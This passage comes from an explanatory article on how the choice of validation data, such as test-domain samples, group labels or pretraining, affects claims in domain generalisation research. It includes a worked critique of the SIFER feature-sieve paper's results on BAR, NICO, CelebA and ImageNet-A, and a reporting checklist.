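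Spurious-Fourier, one of Gagnon-Audet and colleagues' synthetic datasets, is a version of Colored MNIST built from signals instead of digits. High frequencies replace shape and low frequencies replace colour, and each is exactly as reliable as the feature it replaces. When they validated on the training domains, all nine algorithms scored between 9% and 11%. When they validated on the test domain, ERM reached only 12.1%, while IRM reached 58.8% and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between domains, reached 63.7%.

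This is useful information about the algorithms, because the searches for IRM and VREx, unlike the search for ERM, produced models that made substantial use of the high frequencies. But it is not evidence that a developer could have found those models without test-domain data. The advantage also did not carry over to five real-world datasets, where IRM and VREx averaged lower than ERM whether or not the selection used the test domain.

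### The argument for

Tiwari and Shenoy have in mind a developer who has a few vetted examples but can't relabel the training data. The argument for using these examples runs as follows:

1. The developer wants an accurate model for a particular target and has no need to rank methods.
2. The vetted examples can show which candidates rely on the wrong feature, and ordinary validation data can't.
3. The developer should therefore choose with the vetted examples, because ignoring them risks deploying a worse model.

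Tiwari and Shenoy also describe this as a way to achieve certain kinds of domain generalisation. That description is accurate if the vetted examples have a different shift from the target, but too strong if they come from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz class a task with labelled training data from the target as transfer learning.

The name matters because it determines what to compare the method with. A developer who has labelled target examples could train on them as well as use them for selection. A claim that selection is useful in this situation therefore needs a comparison with methods that train on the same examples, such as last-layer retraining.

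### Whether the two arguments conflict

The two arguments start from different facts. A benchmark's organisers stipulate that no labelled target examples exist, but a hospital with 300 checked scans has some, so the stipulation doesn't apply to it. One can therefore consistently hold that the hospital should use its scans and that the resulting accuracy is no evidence about hospitals that supplied no scans.

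Gagnon-Audet and colleagues say that querying the test domain is never valid in practice, but they are discussing domain generalisation, where the developer has no test-domain data by definition. Their statement would rule out the hospital's approach only if taken out of that context.

The arguments do conflict when a researcher tunes on target images, as the hospital does, and then makes the benchmark's claim that the method generalises to unseen distributions. In that case the strict argument is right. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake by validating only on the training domains when the question is whether IRM would help the hospital. On Colored MNIST, this would lead the researcher to conclude that IRM is useless.

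The strict view has a cost of its own. On a shift like that of Colored MNIST, a benchmark that permits selection only on the training domains can't reward an algorithm for producing a shape model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz respond by making selection part of the algorithm. Choosing hyperparameters requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, just as training does, and they regard an algorithm without a way to make this choice as incomplete. They make two recommendations:

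- Whoever proposes a domain generalisation algorithm should also specify how to select its hyperparameters.
- Researchers should flag every result that used oracle selection, and should set rules that limit access to the test domain.

They accept that incomplete algorithms can be stepping stones to better ones and allow oracle results for studying them, but warn against comparing those results with baselines tuned without an oracle. On this view, IRM with a penalty strength chosen on the target is incomplete because it still needs a way to choose that strength without target data.

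### When group labels count as oracle access

Many debiasing methods don't use target examples for selection but do need group labels, such as the background in each validation photograph. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that selecting by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim to need no group information. This would apply to Just Train Twice, whose results depended heavily on such selection.

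The term "oracle" is reasonable for selection by worst-group validation accuracy, even if all the validation images come from the training distribution and the developer never sees a test image. The test score in these benchmarks is worst-group accuracy over the same groups, so the developer knows which feature a classifier must avoid to score well and can reject every candidate that relies on it.

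Gagnon-Audet and colleagues see no problem with a similar rule on two of their datasets, one for forecasting electricity demand and one for recognising emotions in conversation. All the domains, such as the months of the year and public holidays, occur in the training data, and the goal is to do well on the domain where the model performs worst. The domain labels are part of the task, so a developer can select by worst-domain performance without using extra information.

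Whether group labels give a method an unfair advantage depends on what is claimed about it. A developer who used group labels to set the hyperparameters of Just Train Twice can accurately say that the method needs no group labels for training, but not that it needs none at all.

### What each level of access supports

The table lists the strongest claim that a good test score can support, depending on the data used for selection.

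| Data used for selection | Strongest claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains only | The method and its selection rule cope with the tested shift without any shifted examples | Performance under other shifts |
| Examples with another shift | The method copes with the tested shift when the developer can supply examples with the other one | Whether a different validation shift would have worked |
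| Group labels on data from the training distribution | The method reduces reliance on a known feature, given labels for that feature at selection | Reliance on features that nobody labelled |
| A target sample that doesn't overlap with the test set | A sample of this size is enough to choose a model with this accuracy for this target | Performance on other targets, and whether training on the sample would work better |
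| The test set itself | The search produced at least one model that classifies these test examples this well | Accuracy on new examples, even from the same target |

Claims nearer the top are more general but not always more useful. The hospital with 300 scans needs to know what the fourth row describes, and a method with an excellent result in the first row might still make poor use of those scans.

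The second row also requires that the researchers chose the validation shift before seeing any test results. If they tried three validation sets and kept the one that led to the highest test score, they selected on the test set.

### Access through other routes

A study can select its final model using only the training domains and still use information about the test domain through the range of hyperparameters it searches, as Gagnon-Audet and colleagues warn. For example, if a researcher knows from earlier runs which penalty strengths work on the test domain and searches only among those, every random draw benefits from the earlier test results. Yu and colleagues note that DomainBed's rules still allow this, because researchers can customise and narrow the search space.

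Researchers can also use knowledge of the shift when they design the method. The domains in Rotated MNIST differ only in how far the digits are turned, so a researcher could do well by rotating the training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule this out for their synthetic datasets, where it is known in advance which features will generalise, but they consider it sensible to use prior knowledge on datasets whose domains arise naturally.

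Extra annotations can also give a method information about the test distribution, though less obviously. Some methods for VQA-CP train on records of which image regions people looked at while answering. These records exist for only some of the training questions, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* notes that the answers to those questions are distributed more like the test set than the full training set. Nobody seems to have measured how much the methods gained from this.

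Yu and colleagues are mainly concerned about pretraining. Most image studies start from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and some test domains contain similar photographs. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer of such a network gave an average test accuracy of 67.9%, while fine-tuning the whole network gave 65.5%. When they started from a network pretrained without labels, retraining the last layer gave 43.4% and fine-tuning the whole network gave 57.3%. They conclude that high scores on domains similar to ImageNet come more from ImageNet than from the training domains. Developers can still use pretraining, but researchers who compare debiasing methods may end up measuring how well each one preserves the pretrained features.

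To limit the effect of oracle selection, they recommend testing each trained model on several domains. They used DomainNet and NICO++, a collection of photographs with varied backgrounds. They split each dataset's six domains into two groups of three, then trained on one group and tested on the other. The table shows how many points of average test accuracy a researcher gains by selecting hyperparameters on the test domains instead of the training domains, when the same setting must be used for one, two or three test domains.

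| Test domains | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The gain can't grow as more test domains share a setting, because a shared setting can't beat the best setting for each domain separately. The experiment therefore shows only how much the gain shrinks, which is between 35% and 79% with three domains. All the gains are small compared with the 55 points that IRM gained on Colored MNIST. Using several test domains would also offer little protection if they all reversed the same spurious feature.

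### A worked example: the feature sieve

Tiwari and Shenoy evaluated their feature sieve, SIFER, on several photo datasets, with different validation data for each. They report the share of each validation set that conflicts with the bias in the training data, so readers can place each result in the table of claims.

| Test data | Conflicting share of the validation data | Selection score | Level of access |
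|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, OOD validation | 100% | Average accuracy | Target sample, possibly overlapping with the test set |
| BAR, in-distribution validation | 0% | Average accuracy | Training distribution only |
| NICO | 10% | Average accuracy | Target sample |
| CelebA | 0.9% | Accuracy averaged over groups | Group labels |
| ImageNet-A | 0% | Average accuracy | Training distribution only |

#### BAR

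In BAR's training set, each of the six actions appears only in its typical setting, such as climbing on rocks. The test images show the same actions in other settings, such as climbing on ice. BAR has no validation set, so Tiwari and Shenoy made one from 20% of the test images and another from 20% of the training images. They call validating on training images harder and more realistic. The table gives test accuracy for the four methods they list with both validation sets.

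| Method | OOD validation | In-distribution validation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.9% | 35.3% | 16.5 points |
| Learning from Failure | 63.0% | 48.2% | 14.8 points |
| Diversity penalty | 67.1% | 64.4% | 2.7 points |
| SIFER | 72.1% | 65.8% | 6.3 points |

SIFER beats ERM by 20 points in one setting and by 30 in the other, so the claim that it beats ERM doesn't depend on shifted validation images. The two columns must stay separate because comparing SIFER's 72.1% with ERM's 35.3% would give a lead of 37 points, more than 16 of which come from the difference between ERM's results in the two settings.

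The last column does not isolate the effect of the OOD validation images. In the second setting, SIFER presumably trained on only 80% of the training images, because the rest were used for validation. The sieves also differed, since tuning on the OOD images gave an auxiliary network of depth 2 and a forgetting step every 30 batches, while tuning on the in-distribution images gave a depth of 4 and a step every 70 batches.

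A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't give a source for its baseline figures. Some have a standard deviation and others don't, which suggests that at least some are from earlier publications. ERM's standard deviation is 5.9 points with OOD validation and 0.5 without, so its two figures may well come from different experiments. The diversity penalty figures are for a larger network than the other methods used.

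It is also unclear whether the methods in the OOD column had the same access. Tiwari and Shenoy mention that methods that give more weight to conflicting training examples typically add some conflicting examples from the test set to the training data, amounting to 1%. If any baseline in that column did this, it trained on test images, whereas SIFER used such images only for selection.

The paper also does not state whether the validation images stayed in the test set. If they did, one in five test images was also used to choose the model. If selection inflates accuracy on those images by $b$ points, it raises the reported score by $0.2b$. SIFER's lead over Debian, the next-best method in the OOD setting, is 2.2 points, so the overlap could explain all of it only if $b$ were 11. In the earlier calculations, inflation of that size required choosing among 100 independent candidates with only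 100 validation examples, so the overlap probably accounts for a minor part of the lead.

If Tiwari and Shenoy did remove the validation images, any baseline copied from a paper that used the full test set would refer to a different set of images, which also weakens the comparison. In either case, a lead of 2.2 points is weak evidence when Debian's standard deviation is 2.9. Under in-distribution validation, SIFER's lead of 1.4 points over the diversity penalty is also weak evidence, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

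The abstract's claim of a 3.2% relative gain on BAR matches the comparison with Debian, so it comes from the setting with OOD validation. The abstract also stresses that the method doesn't depend on prior knowledge of spurious features. SIFER's training uses no such knowledge, but someone has to know the bias to collect validation images that break it. The result with in-distribution validation therefore fits the claim about prior knowledge better.

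#### NICO

The NICO experiment uses ten kinds of animals, each shown in seven contexts in the training set. The validation and test sets add three new contexts. SIFER scored 86.2%, compared with 75.9% for ERM and 85.2% for DecAug, the best baseline that Tiwari and Shenoy consider comparable. They conclude that SIFER is valuable for zero-shot domain generalisation, where "zero-shot" implies that the developer had no examples from the new contexts. Tiwari and Shenoy trained SIFER without such examples, but they chose its hyperparameters and stopping time using a validation set that contained them.

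The effect on selection was probably small, because conflicting examples make up only 10% of the validation set. A candidate that is nine points better on them loses to one that is just over one point better on the rest.

Conflicting images make up the same 10% share of the test set, which limits what the result shows about new contexts. Even if SIFER had been 50 points more accurate than ERM on those images, that would account for only five points of its ten-point overall lead. The rest must come from familiar contexts, or from differences in how the two models were trained. Separate accuracies for familiar and new contexts would show how much each contributes to the lead.

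#### CelebA

On CelebA, Tiwari and Shenoy chose hyperparameters and stopping times by "unbiased" accuracy, which gives equal weight to each combination of hair colour and gender. Computing this score requires the gender label of every validation image. But their results table marks their method, SIFER, as using no spurious attributes, and they state that none of their experiments used knowledge of which attributes are spurious.

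Yu and colleagues describe this case. The accurate claim is that SIFER needs no gender labels on the training images. How well it would do if selected by average accuracy is unknown, and other methods' large drops on CelebA are a reason not to assume it would do equally well.

SIFER reached 89.0% unbiased accuracy, and LWBC, the best method that the table lists as using no attributes, reached 88.9%. Their standard deviations are 0.9 and 1.6 points, so the two are indistinguishable even before considering how each was selected.

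#### ImageNet-A

The result on ImageNet-A supports the most general claim (the first row of the table of claims), with the reservation that the network started from ImageNet weights. This test set consists of photographs that models trained on ImageNet misclassify. Tiwari and Shenoy trained on ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and selected on its ordinary validation images, none of which they count as conflicting. SIFER scored 40.0% on ImageNet-A, against 36.0% for LWBC and 24.9% for ERM.

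The paper's 97.8% accuracy on ImageNet-9 itself was measured on the validation images used to select the model, so it is somewhat too high. The paper does label it as a validation score.

### Current practice

Benchmarks now often include written selection rules. DomainBed reserves 20% of every domain for selection, so the selection data and test data don't overlap, even for its oracle results. Kaggle's contests likewise use separate data for feedback and the final ranking.

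Gagnon-Audet and colleagues keep DomainBed's rule for oracle selection on synthetic datasets but use a different rule on real data, where models often overfit by the end of training. There, they pick the checkpoint from each run with the highest accuracy on the training domains, then compare these checkpoints on the test domain. Both rules allow one query of the test domain per run.

Published results with and without test-domain access sometimes have different winners. On recordings of brain activity from people who imagined moving one hand, group DRO came first among nine algorithms with training-domain validation, at 64.8%. With test-domain access, it scored 64.5% and ERM scored 65.3%. These differences are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, which is a good reason not to announce a winner.

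Individual papers are less consistent. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group labels throughout to select by worst-group accuracy. Its method also needs those labels for training, so this selection gives the method no information beyond what it openly requires. But on Waterbirds and CelebA, the paper takes its results for all six baselines from three earlier publications, so readers have to consult those to find out how each baseline was selected.

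Copied figures for the same method can differ by more than the improvements that researchers report. Group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 78.6% on Waterbirds in the 2025 paper, but 91.4% in the earlier comparison with last-layer retraining. The new method scores 91.2%, which is almost 13 points above the first figure and slightly below the second. Both selection and training details may contribute to the gap, but a reader can't separate their effects unless the papers describe both.

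### A reporting checklist

A reader needs the following information to judge what a result supports:

1. The source of the selection data, and how they differ from both the training data and the test data. "OOD validation set" is too vague, because it could mean another hospital or a fifth of the test images.
2. The number of selection examples, in total and in the smallest group. If people vetted them, the report should also describe what they checked.
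3. Any overlap with the test set, including different images of the same patient or scene. If the researchers removed examples from a standard test set, they should rescore the baselines on what is left.
4. The exact selection score and every label needed to compute it. A method that selects by group-averaged accuracy uses group labels.
5. The number of queries, counting every checkpoint scored as well as every hyperparameter setting. The report should give the search range and explain how the researchers chose it. SIFER's paper gives the ranges but not the number of settings tried.
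6. The access that each baseline had. Baselines should get the same selection data, score and number of queries, and the report should mark copied figures. Teney and colleagues ask researchers to tune baselines with as much care as their own method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed how much this can matter when their ERM models beat the best published results on four datasets, although a larger network probably helped.
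7. The results under a second selection rule, normally validation on the training distribution. Both rules should choose from the same trained candidates, so that any difference comes from selection alone. Repeating the whole search with new random settings, as DomainBed does, shows how much of the difference is luck.

For example, suppose a team wants to distinguish cows from camels on unfamiliar backgrounds. It chooses among 20 settings of a new method by accuracy on 200 checked photographs taken on roads, and tests on 800 other road photographs that show different animals. It allows ERM the same 20 queries. The new method scores 88% and ERM 71%. When the team selects from the same candidates using ordinary validation photographs, the scores are 74% and 70%.

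From these figures, readers can see that most of the 17-point lead depends on having the 200 road photographs, and that a developer without such photographs could expect a lead of about four points. Developers who have them still need to know how ERM would perform if its last layer were retrained on the same 200.
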